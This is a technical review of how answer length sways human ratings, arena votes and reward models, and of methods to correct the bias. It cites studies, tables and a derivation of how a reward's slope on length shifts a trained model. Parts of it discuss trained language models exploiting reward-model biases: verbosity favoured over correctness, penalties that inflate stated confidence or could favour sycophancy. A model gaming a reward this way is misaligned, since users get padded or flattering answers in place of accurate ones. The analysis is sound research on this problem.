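Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what people say they want with what they reward. They used PRISM, one of the datasets on which Imai and colleagues tested MixDPO. Participants first rated the importance of attributes such as factuality, helpfulness and safety on sliders from 0 to 100. Length was not among these attributes. Participants then wrote prompts and rated up to four answers to each opening prompt on a scale from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 language models, rated by 1,396 people.

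Chen and colleagues regressed the ratings on 12 features of the text, with a separate constant for each conversation, language model and position on the screen. Because each conversation has its own constant, the estimates come from comparing one person's ratings of different answers to the same prompt. Six of the 12 results are below.

| Feature of the answer | Did the survey ask about a matching attribute? | Rating points per standard deviation | Standard error |
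|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 | 0.31 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Yes, helpfulness | +3.69 | 0.19 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | No | −2.14 | 0.20 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 | 0.19 |
| Coherence | Yes, good writing | +1.58 | 0.22 |
| Warnings and caveats | Yes, safety | +0.05 | 0.16 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings. A difference of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating difference of about 5.0 to 6.2 points (95% interval), roughly a tenth of the 52-point gap between the best and worst answers in a typical conversation.

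The answers were short, though. The PRISM researchers told the language models to stay under 50 words, partly to limit the influence of length (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, *PRISM-X*, 2026), and the median answer was 57 words. In written feedback, at least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. Chen and colleagues counted these requests with keyword rules that missed most of the indirect ones. The 5.56 points are therefore mainly evidence that people wanted more than a short paragraph, and little evidence of whether they would prefer 900 words to 600.

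Two results suggest that people valued the content of longer answers. The weight on length rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of extra prompt length, and it was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones. Answers usually have more to cover when the prompt is long or the topic is controversial.

Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. Chen and colleagues estimate that someone who had asked for shorter answers in every other conversation would give length a weight near zero. The link was weaker but still held when they counted only requests from earlier conversations, so the ratings partly reflect a lasting preference about length. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length is 0.23, with a standard deviation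 of 0.17 between people. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people tend to rate longer answers lower.

### Is length a sign of accuracy?

After each conversation, participants rated the answer they had chosen on the same attributes as in the survey. They tended to rate longer answers as more "factual and informative", with a standardised association of 0.09. The density of numbers and names, which Chen and colleagues intended as a measure of factual content, had an association of only 0.01 with this rating. These results are consistent with people using length as a cue for accuracy, but the survey item combines two attributes, and a longer answer can easily be more informative without being more accurate.

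A sharper test uses the sliders. If people reward length because it suggests accuracy, those who put factuality ahead of other attributes should reward length more. They did not, with an estimated difference of −0.03 points per standard deviation of priority (standard error 0.36). This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the sliders were poor at predicting the weight on any feature of the text. Averaged over the seven attributes and their matching features, people who gave an attribute higher priority weighted its feature only 0.09 points more (standard error 0.08).

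Participants who gave an attribute high priority on the sliders gave higher ratings to language models that other participants had found strong on it. When Chen and colleagues entered other participants' impressions and the text features in the same regression, the average effect was 0.85 points for the impressions and 0.00 for the text features. A developer could therefore learn from a slider that someone cares about factuality, but not how many extra words that person would accept for it.

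The effect of length could also reflect something unmeasured. The constants for language models rule out one version of this, in which better models write more. In later turns, participants compared two answers from the same model, and longer answers still got higher ratings, by 1.84 points per standard deviation of length. This figure is smaller, perhaps partly because two answers from one model usually differ less in length. Nobody checked the answers for errors, so if a model's longer answers also tend to be more accurate, the effect of accuracy would be attributed to length.

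### From rating points to words

In the regression, one standard deviation of similarity to the prompt offsets 0.66 standard deviations of length (3.69 divided by 5.56). If the errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated, the 95% interval is about 0.56 to 0.76.

Chen and colleagues measured length as the logarithm of the word count, so a standard deviation corresponds to a percentage change rather than a fixed number of words. They don't report the size of that standard deviation, which is needed to convert their result into words. If it is 0.3, then 0.66 standard deviations is a 22% increase, or 13 words on a 57-word answer. If it is 0.7, the increase is 59%, or 34 words. With a logarithm, each extra word also necessarily has a smaller effect in a longer answer, so going from 30 words to 60 adds as many points as going from 300 to 600.

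Even with that number, the data couldn't provide an exchange rate between words and factual errors, because the regression contains no count of errors.

### How an arena adjusts for length

Arenas, voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, have another reason to measure the effect of length, because a model could climb the ranking by writing longer answers without being better. Chatbot Arena introduced an adjustment called style control in 2024. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) extended it to compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The dataset had 137,293 decisive votes, of which 127,092 had every measurement needed, covering 116 language models.

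An ordinary arena ranking is a logit with one coefficient for each language model. Style control adds the gaps in presentation between the two answers:

log-odds(A wins) = β_A − β_B + γ₁·(gap in length) + γ₂·(gap in bold text) + …

Each gap is measured in standard deviations. The β terms measure how well each model does when presentation is equal, and the γ terms measure how strongly each kind of presentation is associated with winning. Because every model has its own coefficient, a model whose answers are always long and always popular contributes to its own β rather than to γ₁. The evidence on length comes from how votes shift when the length gap between two models is larger or smaller than usual.

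When the equation also includes formatting, vocabulary and sentence structure, an answer that is one standard deviation longer has 8.3% higher odds of winning (95% interval 5.7% to 10.6%), enough to turn an even contest into a 52–48 one. If one model beats another in 55% of votes and its answers are usually one standard deviation longer, adjusting only for length would lower its predicted share to 53%.

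| Votes included | Change in the odds of winning per standard deviation of extra length |
|---|---|
| All | +8.3% |
| Randomly paired models only | +5.0% |
| After one message from the user | +10.9% |
| After several messages | +7.7% |
| Shorter answers (below the median length) | +44.6% |
| Longer answers (above the median length) | +6.3% |

The effect of added length differs most, by far, between short and long answers. In log-odds, it is six times as large for short answers as for long ones. The median answer has 691 tokens, many times the length of those in PRISM, so both datasets suggest that people want short answers to be longer and care much less once an answer is already long. A reward model that added the same amount to the score for every word would therefore have the wrong exchange rate between length and quality for either short or long answers.

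The 8.3% probably understates the total association between length and winning. One of the vocabulary measures is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which falls as a text gets longer. Answers with a lower value won more often, so the coefficient for this measure includes part of the association that would otherwise be attributed to length. Zilinskas and colleagues couldn't tell which votes came from the same person, so their intervals may be too narrow.

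### How much model quality does length offset?

We can't convert the arena result into a number of words either, because Zilinskas and colleagues don't give the standard deviation of the length gap. But we can compare the effect of length with differences in model rating. On the arena's scale, a gap of 400 rating points multiplies the odds of winning by 10, so an 8.3% increase in the odds per standard deviation is worth about 14 points. A model rated 100 points lower would lose 64% of votes at equal presentation, and its answer would need to be about 7 standard deviations longer to make up the difference. Hardly any answers differ by that much, so on this estimate length can decide close contests but can't make up for a model being much weaker.

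Length also helps little in predicting individual votes. Adding it to a logit model that already included formatting raised the share of votes classified correctly only from 63.5% to 63.7%, so this kind of accuracy test would hardly reveal a wrong weight on length.

Zilinskas and colleagues stress that the coefficient doesn't show why longer answers win. If voters used length as a cue because they knew little about the two models, its effect should fall as the conversation went on. In their data, the effect of bold text does fall, from 15.8% to 3.1%, but the drop for length is small and not statistically significant. This only hints that length works differently from bold text, because users decide whether to continue a conversation.

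They also tested whether the adjusted ranking agrees better with measures of ability that don't depend on votes, as it should if presentation were only a distraction. The rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, fell from 0.72 to 0.64 across 38 models after the full adjustment. Agreement fell on six of the seven benchmarks. The 95% intervals for all seven changes include zero, but the results are consistent with the idea that longer and better-formatted answers come partly from more capable models.

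### What a reward model can learn from such votes

Researchers noticed the effect of length on reward models well before these two studies. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal, Xu and Durrett, 2024) investigated it, and Chen and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that models trained to predict human preferences favour longer answers.

The arena results suggest how a reward model can learn a larger bonus for formatting than people's preferences justify. The logit controls for which language model wrote each answer, and an ordinary reward model doesn't. When Zilinskas and colleagues left out the coefficients for language models, the effect of bold text rose from 11.0% to 29.1%, which in log-odds is 2.4 times as large. Models that use more bold text, lists and headings also tend to win more, with a correlation of 0.60 between average formatting and rating. A reward model trained on these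 votes would learn the larger association unless it could detect what makes the stronger models' answers better.

They don't give the equivalent figures for length, but length can absorb the effect of missing attributes in the same way. The reward model's bonus for length can therefore be too large even if every vote is reasonable.

### Five reward models on school arithmetic

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models directly in *One Bias After Another*, using questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Each question had a concise correct answer, averaging 171 words, and a wrong answer, averaging 184. A language model then rewrote the correct answers to be more verbose, which raised their average length to 477 words.

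The table below shows how often each of five reward models scored the correct answer above the wrong one. If an extra 306 words made no difference, the two percentages in each row would be equal.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Rough number of extra words at which right and wrong tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0 (extra words help) |
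| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 360 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 650 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 680 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 930 |

The last column converts the percentages into an exchange rate. The conversion assumes that a correct answer's lead over a wrong one of equal length is normally distributed across questions, and that every extra word lowers the score by the same amount. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, a win rate of 81.2% then means an average lead of 0.89 standard deviations, and 56.2% means 0.16. So 306 words reduced the lead by 0.73 standard deviations, and eliminating the remaining 0.16 would take about 65 more. The verbose correct answer was already 293 words longer than the wrong one, so the two would tie on average at about 360 extra words.

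These figures are rough. All four non-zero ties lie beyond the lengths that Fein and colleagues tested. There was also no second rewrite or placebo edit, so part of the apparent length penalty may be due to less clear explanations.

The four newer models score verbose arithmetic lower, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for long answers. Many readers would agree with the direction of this penalty, but its size is harder to defend. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, verbosity erased the correct answer's lead on at least a quarter of the questions. The model could therefore pass a test of whether length moves the score in the right direction and still fail a test of how much length counts relative to correctness.

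The DeBERTa model, which is older, has a different fault in that it hardly distinguishes right from wrong sums. When the two answers are about equally long, it does no better than chance, so even a modest bonus for length would dominate the score. It gets the trade-off between length and correctness wrong at least partly because it gives correctness almost no weight, and removing the length bonus wouldn't fix that. After Fein and colleagues removed most of the bonus, its win rate with verbose answers fell to 46.6%, again close to chance.

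Fein and colleagues tested only reward models. Without people's choices between the same answers, we can't tell whether the models' scores exaggerate a preference people have or reflect one they don't. The two studies of people don't answer this either, because they found a preference for longer answers in general conversation. Someone who likes a fuller answer about politics may well be annoyed by 477 words on an arithmetic problem.

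### When a correction raises the correlation

Fein and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models without retraining them. They averaged the last layer's activations for verbose correct answers and for concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction for length. They removed the component along that direction from each answer's activations before scoring it. This worked for most of the models on the arithmetic questions. AllenAI-Llama-8B's win rate with verbose answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, which by the method above would move the tie from 360 extra words to about 1,250.

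Next they applied the same correction to answers from RewardBench 2, a benchmark with many kinds of prompt, and measured the rank correlation between score and length. The last two columns in this table come from another experiment, in which each reward model scored 64 answers to the same prompt. Those columns show ordinary correlations within a prompt, before any correction.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2, before correction | RewardBench 2, after correction | Within prompts, open-ended instructions | Within prompts, arithmetic |
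|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.067 | +0.168 | +0.297 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | 0.441 | −0.061 | +0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.305 | +0.134 | +0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.305 | +0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.496 | +0.088 | −0.024 |

The correction nearly eliminated the correlation for DeBERTa but raised it for all four newer models. For AllenAI-Llama-8B the rise is clearly larger than sampling error, since the 95% intervals are 0.350 to 0.389 before and 0.423 to 0.460 after. Fein and colleagues describe the other three rises as not significant. (For Skywork-Llama-8B they print an interval of 0.256 to 0.298 around a corrected value of 0.305, so one of those numbers must be a mistake.)

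The rise makes sense given how Fein and colleagues built the correction. AllenAI-Llama-8B gave verbose answers lower scores on arithmetic, so removing that penalty raises the scores of long answers everywhere, including on RewardBench 2, where long answers already scored higher. The researchers present the rise as undoing an overcorrection in the model's training, but someone who looked only at RewardBench 2 would conclude that the correction had made a length bias worse.

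Much of the disagreement comes from pooling answers to different prompts. The constant added to each prompt's scores is arbitrary. If prompts that call for long answers happen to have high constants, score and length will be correlated across the benchmark even if length makes no difference to any single comparison. For the open-ended instructions, Fein and colleagues report an average absolute correlation of 0.316 when they pooled the prompts and 0.10 within prompts. Only the within-prompt correlation is relevant to which answer to a prompt scores highest.

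Even within a prompt, a correlation between length and reward can reflect differences in quality rather than an effect of length. Among the arithmetic answers, the wrong ones were slightly longer than the concise correct ones, so a reward model that scored answers only on correctness would tend to show a small negative correlation, as two of the Skywork models did. On open-ended instructions, a positive correlation could mean that the longer answers were more complete. Reber and colleagues used RATE to show how much such a comparison can overstate the reward for length.

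When Fein and colleagues fitted separate corrections to the open-ended and arithmetic answers, the average correlation within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on open-ended answers and from 0.076 to 0.007 on arithmetic. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the arithmetic correlation moved negligibly away from zero, from −0.005 to −0.008, although they say it moved towards zero for all five models.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

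Zilinskas and colleagues recommend randomly varying an answer's presentation while keeping its content fixed. That would work well for bold text, but an experiment on length needs at least two kinds of longer answer, one that adds new, relevant information and one that repeats information already in the original.

It also needs to vary what labellers know. Half could see only the answers, and the other half could also see a fact-check confirming that both versions are accurate. If people use length as a sign of accuracy, the fact-check should remove that reason to prefer the longer version. The table shows what each explanation predicts when labellers compare a longer version with the original.

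| Longer version | Shown to labellers | People value the content | Length is a sign of accuracy | Length stands in for something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New information | Answers alone | Longer wins | Longer wins | About even |
| New information | With fact-check | Longer wins | About even | About even |
| Repetition | Answers alone | Shorter wins, or about even | Longer wins | About even |
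| Repetition | With fact-check | Shorter wins, or about even | About even | About even |

The explanations can all be partly true, and the results would then fall between these patterns. The last column applies only if the edits don't change the unmeasured attribute, so someone would have to check that the longer versions aren't also clearer or better organised.

To test whether a reward model exaggerates people's preference, the developer would use it to score the same versions, plus some with a factual error, and run the ratio check from the fourth section. To learn whether the model matches the choices it was trained on, the comparison should use labellers who saw the answers alone.

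The number of comparisons needed depends on how long the original answers are. Each row of the table would need about 4,900 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that the longer version wins 52% of the time, as in the arena overall. If lengthening a short answer raised its odds of winning by 44.6%, as in the shorter half of the arena data, the longer version would win 59% of the time, and about 240 comparisons per row would be enough.

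## What a wrong exchange rate does to the trained model, and how to correct it

If such an experiment shows that a reward model rewards length more than people's choices justify, the damage to the trained language model depends on how hard training pushes it towards high scores. A developer can roughly estimate this damage before training begins.

### From a slope to a change in length

For each prompt, training looks for the answer probabilities π that maximise

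average score − k · KL(π, π₀).

Here π₀ is the starting model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the second section. The weight k sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model (it is not the noise multiplier that k stood for earlier). Making an answer y slightly more probable changes the total at the rate score(y) − k·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − k. At the best π this rate is the same for every answer, since otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would raise the total. It follows that

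π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(score(y)/k) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Now let the starting model's answer lengths L be Gaussian, with mean m and standard deviation s, and independent of the other attributes. If the score has a slope of b on length, the new density of L is proportional to

exp(−(L − m)²/(2s²) + bL/k).

Completing the square gives another Gaussian with the same standard deviation, s, and a mean of m + bs²/k. If length is measured in hundreds of words, with s = 2 and k = 0.1, the intended slope of b = −0.1 shortens the average answer by 400 words. Fit 1's slope of +0.2 lengthens it by 800 words.

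Lowering k moves the model further under any score, so a fair comparison between scores holds the KL divergence fixed. If errors are also Gaussian and independent of length, the average gain in the intended score is

correlation × (standard deviation of the intended score) × √(2·KL),

where the correlation is between the fitted and intended scores across the starting model's answers. The last column below uses a standard deviation of 1 error.

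| Score | Formula | Change in average length at k = 0.1 | Share of the possible gain at equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | −1.0e − 0.1L | −400 words | 100% |
| Fit 1 | −0.5e + 0.2L | +800 words | 64% |
| Fit 2 | −0.4e − 0.2L | −800 words | 83% |
| Fit 3 | −2e − 0.2L | −800 words | 100% |

Fits 2 and 3 shorten answers by the same amount, so you can't tell from the trained model's average answer length whether the exchange rate is right. With fit 3, doubling k produces exactly the intended model, but no value of k does so with fit 2.

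These amounts are only rough guides. If the starting answers average 500 words, the intended score would lower the average to 100 with a standard deviation of 200, so 31% of answers would have a negative length. Only about one starting answer in 32,000 is at least 800 words longer than average, and the reward model's slope may be quite different for answers that long. Changes in slope matter even at ordinary lengths. The curved score from the first section also has a slope of −0.1 at 500 words, but it would shorten answers by 222 words instead of 400 because its slope flattens as they get shorter. Training also usually stops before the optimum, and many training programs rescale the scores, which changes the effective k.

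### Removing length or setting its price

Many corrections try to make length irrelevant to the score, which is right only if extra words are neither good nor bad in themselves. Removing length from fit 1 leaves −0.5e and raises the share of the possible gain from 64% to 98%. That is nearly as good as the intended score because this designer cares little about length. Removing length works less well for a designer who would accept only 200 extra words to avoid an error. Fit 2 already has that designer's exchange rate, so removing length from it would lower the share from 100% to 71%.

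To correct the exchange rate, the developer needs a target rate from a ratio check. Suppose the target is that one error should lower the score as much as 1,000 extra words. Fit 1 subtracts 0.5 points per error, so it should also subtract 0.05 points per 100 words. It currently adds 0.2, so the developer should subtract 0.25 points per 100 words from its score. Fit 2 should subtract 0.04 points per 100 words but currently subtracts 0.2, so the developer should add 0.16. Because fit 2 already penalizes length too much, a routine length penalty would make it worse.

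The sign estimator and semiparametric fitting change how a developer fits the reward model to the choices. Other corrections change the training data, the network or the reinforcement learning.

### Training on edited answers

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) introduces Crome, a method that adds controlled edits of answers to the training pairs. A language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factuality and relevance, then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. Crome labels the better version as preferred.

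An edit that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, so the reward model could still learn to score longer answers higher. Crome therefore reuses the two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither is relevant to it. It does the same with pairs from the original data. Srivastava and colleagues keep only the new pairs that a reward model trained on the original data misranks or ranks with low confidence.

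The preference labels can correct the sign of an attribute's effect, but if the version without the error always wins, they don't determine how much an error should lower the score, as with the dangerous drug doses. The ties push the effect of length towards zero, at least for irrelevant answers. A developer could instead use ties to set an exchange rate, by pairing an answer with a version that has one error fewer and 1,000 more words, and labelling the pair a tie. The loss for a tie is smallest when the two scores are equal, so these pairs would pull the reward model towards a rate of 1,000 words per error.

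Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. Crome was also more robust on reWordBench, whose rewrites preserve meaning, much like placebo edits. These headline results don't establish the sign or relative size of each attribute's effect.

### Scoring attributes separately

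An earlier method, ODIN (2024), trained separate scores for quality and length, then discarded the length score before training the language model. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ODIN on prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data, and measured the quality of the answers with a larger "gold" reward model. The answers' gold score rose modestly when ODIN was used to pick the best of several, but fell during reinforcement learning with ODIN.

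Their own method, SMORM, keeps the ordinary pairwise score and adds outputs that predict ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. All the outputs share one network, whose training loss is

average of −log σ(gap in pairwise score) + average of (predicted ratings − actual ratings)².

Training the model to predict the ratings pushes its shared features to separate attributes that the pairwise labels may leave mixed. Developers can then use the pairwise score, the mean of the predicted ratings, or an average of the two.

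Zhang and colleagues built reward models from Gemma 2B and used them for reinforcement learning on 20,000 prompts and to pick the best of up to 405 answers. In both tests, using SMORM's pairwise score led to higher gold scores than using ODIN or the other baselines, and averaging in the ratings made little difference. However, the gold scores came from another reward model, which may have the same wrong trade-offs.

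Zhang and colleagues also prove that a high pairwise score guarantees a minimum average rating, if the ratings and the pairwise preferences are positively related. This doesn't ensure that the exchange rate is right, because a high rating on one attribute could make up for a low rating on another. The plain mean sets a default rate of one point of verbosity for one point of coherence. Separate ratings are attractive for setting a rate because a developer could choose different weights, but someone would still have to convert rating points into words and errors. The evidence they give for SMORM is gold scores and scoring accuracy, not sign or ratio checks.

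### Adjusting a finished reward model

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) presents CIRM, a method that avoids retraining by changing a reward model's activations while it scores an answer. CIRM uses 500 examples from RewardBench to find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with one of five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt. It then sets each of these neurons to its median activation for every answer. This changes fewer than 2% of all neurons, so length can still affect the score through the others.

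They compared CIRM with two simpler corrections. A length penalty subtracts 0.001 points from the score for each character. Locally weighted regression estimates how the score varies with length, then subtracts that pattern. The table shows the results for GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters. The last three columns describe Llama-3-8B-Instruct after DPO training on pairs that GRM labelled. GPT-4 Turbo judged Llama's answers against its own.

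| Correction | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard | RM-Bench overall | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% | 2,193 | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 1,571 | 40.2% | 44.5% |
| Locally weighted regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% | 2,119 | 47.6% | 39.8% |
| CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 2,201 | 50.1% | 41.9% |

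If style had no effect on the score, accuracy on Easy and Hard pairs would be about equal. Locally weighted regression makes them nearly equal, while CIRM only narrows the gap from 41 points to 39. Overall accuracy is almost the same for both methods. On another reward model, FsfairX, locally weighted regression overcorrected. Easy accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% and Hard accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1%, but overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

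RM-Bench's standard gives style no weight, so a reward model that ranks Easy pairs correctly because of their style should lose some of that accuracy when a correction works. Shinoda and colleagues instead count a fall in Easy accuracy as damage, and credit CIRM with avoiding it. On RewardBench pairs in which the preferred answer was shorter, CIRM raised accuracy by only about 0.1 points for each reward model.

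The starting Llama model's answers averaged 1,968 characters. Training on uncorrected labels made them 11% longer, while training with the length penalty, which changes the slope, made them 20% shorter. CIRM has the best ordinary win rate, and the length penalty has the best adjusted win rate. Which correction looks better therefore depends on how much length is worth, which these tests of accuracy and win rates can't determine.

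### Controlling length during reinforcement learning

Another option is to leave the reward model alone and add a preference for brevity while training the language model. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) study a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model writes 16 answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

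Adding a brevity bonus directly to the scores can affect answers that receive no bonus. Suppose four answers score 0.60, 0.54, 0.50 and 0.44, for an average of 0.52. If the 0.50 answer is short and gets a bonus of 0.12, the average rises to 0.55. Training now encourages the short answer and discourages the 0.54 answer, which has gone from above average to below it. Weng and colleagues found that GR³, an existing method that builds length into the reward, reversed the sign of 11.7% of advantages on average across three kinds of graded reward, compared with 0.3% when they converted the same rewards to pass or fail.

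The QGLAS method first computes the advantages from the scores alone. It then adds a bonus only to answers that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average for such answers. Their new advantage is A + λh, where A is the original advantage and h rises from 0 to 1 as the answer gets shorter. The multiplier λ is larger when the answers with positive advantages have similar scores, so length counts more when those answers are close in quality.

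Ordinary training raised Qwen3-4B's average benchmark score from 20.5 to 32.0 and its average length from 3,792 tokens to 4,207. QGLAS scored 32.3 with 2,845 tokens, while GR³ scored 29.2 at about the same length as QGLAS. In a single run on the larger GLM-4.7-Flash, QGLAS kept 98.4% of the gain with 32% fewer tokens. Protecting the signs accounts for only part of the benefit. Correcting the reversed signs in GR³ raised the share of the gain it kept from 75.5% to between 80% and 87%, and QGLAS with a fixed λ kept 82%. The token counts include the model's reasoning before the answer, so they don't measure how much shorter the answers themselves were.

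QGLAS treats the reward model's score as quality, so it also inherits any wrong exchange rate in the model. Under fit 1, a correct 300-word answer scores 0.6 and a 1,000-word answer with one error scores 1.5. If a group contained only these two, the correct answer would have a negative advantage and get no brevity bonus. Protecting the sign of an advantage differs from a sign check on an attribute. Weng and colleagues measured benchmark scores and length.

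### When correcting length changes something else

A slope on length also moves every attribute correlated with length in the starting model's answers. The mean of an attribute z shifts by b · cov(z, L)/k, in addition to any effect of its own slope. Suppose longer answers tend to hedge more, and the correlation between length and expressed confidence is −0.3. If confidence has a standard deviation of 1, the covariance is −0.6. The intended slope of −0.1 then shortens the average answer by 400 words and raises confidence by 0.6 standard deviations, although confidence isn't part of the score.

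*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes how a correction aimed at one bias in a reward model can change another and leave true quality no better. This can happen when surface features are correlated with one another and also carry some information about quality. Developers can miss the problem if they check the correction only on a fixed set of answers and not on what the newly trained model writes.

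One experiment demonstrated the effect by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model and subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each level.

| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
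| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes. It's less clear that optimising for confidence caused the loss of accuracy, since shorter answers may leave out useful reasoning.

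The penalty was also a fixed amount, not an estimate of the reward model's length bonus, so it may have been much larger than needed to remove a bias. In the Gaussian model, exactly cancelling a length bonus returns correlated attributes to where they would be without it, and only a larger correction pushes them beyond that point. The Gaussian formula is also very rough. With k = 0.02 and an assumed standard deviation of 50 tokens, it predicts that the heavier penalty would cut 10,000 tokens, but in this run the penalty cut 34.

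Other biases may be tied to length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty could favour sycophancy, though it did not measurably do so in the training run.

They count any change in another bias as redirection, whether that bias gets stronger or weaker. If a starting model's longest answers were also its most flattering, removing a length bonus would reduce flattery too, and this would count as redirection. Developers therefore need to know the direction of each change.

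A length correction can look successful on a fixed test and still leave scores correlated with length elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues tested locally weighted regression, one of Shinoda and colleagues' baselines, on five reward models. When they pooled prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four newer models ended up with negative correlations, three of them larger in size than before. On school arithmetic, all five models ended up with positive correlations. For one model, using the corrected scores to pick among several answers lowered arithmetic accuracy by 3.6 points.

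They also prove that no measure computed only on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if it includes every answer's true quality, because the outcome also depends on the starting model. Removing a length bonus lowers accuracy if that model's longer answers are more accurate and raises it if they are less accurate, but the reward model's results on the fixed set are the same in both cases. The proof assumes that the test answers don't come from the starting model. If they do, a developer who knows k can estimate the outcome by weighting each answer by exp(score/k), though this works poorly when training will favour answers that the starting model rarely writes.

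None of the 30 published corrections surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out the substitution of one bias for another. Twelve improved the quality of the trained model's answers, but lacked the necessary measurements of other biases.

The proposed remedy is to test the original and corrected scores with a short training run, or by picking the best of many answers, using at least two different starting models. The developer then compares true quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. Reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after correction also helps, because halving the scores acts like doubling k. These tests can rule out substitution only among the measured attributes, and they track changes in the trained model, not the exchange rate in the score.

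If quality falls, Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying a range of correction strengths, from none to complete removal of the targeted effect. If a partial correction improves on the original score, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction is removing something useful. A ratio check can give the strength to aim for. Fit 2 needs 80% of the correction that would remove its length effect, which is within the range. Fit 1 needs 125%, because its designer wants a small penalty for length, so a search that stops at complete removal would miss it.
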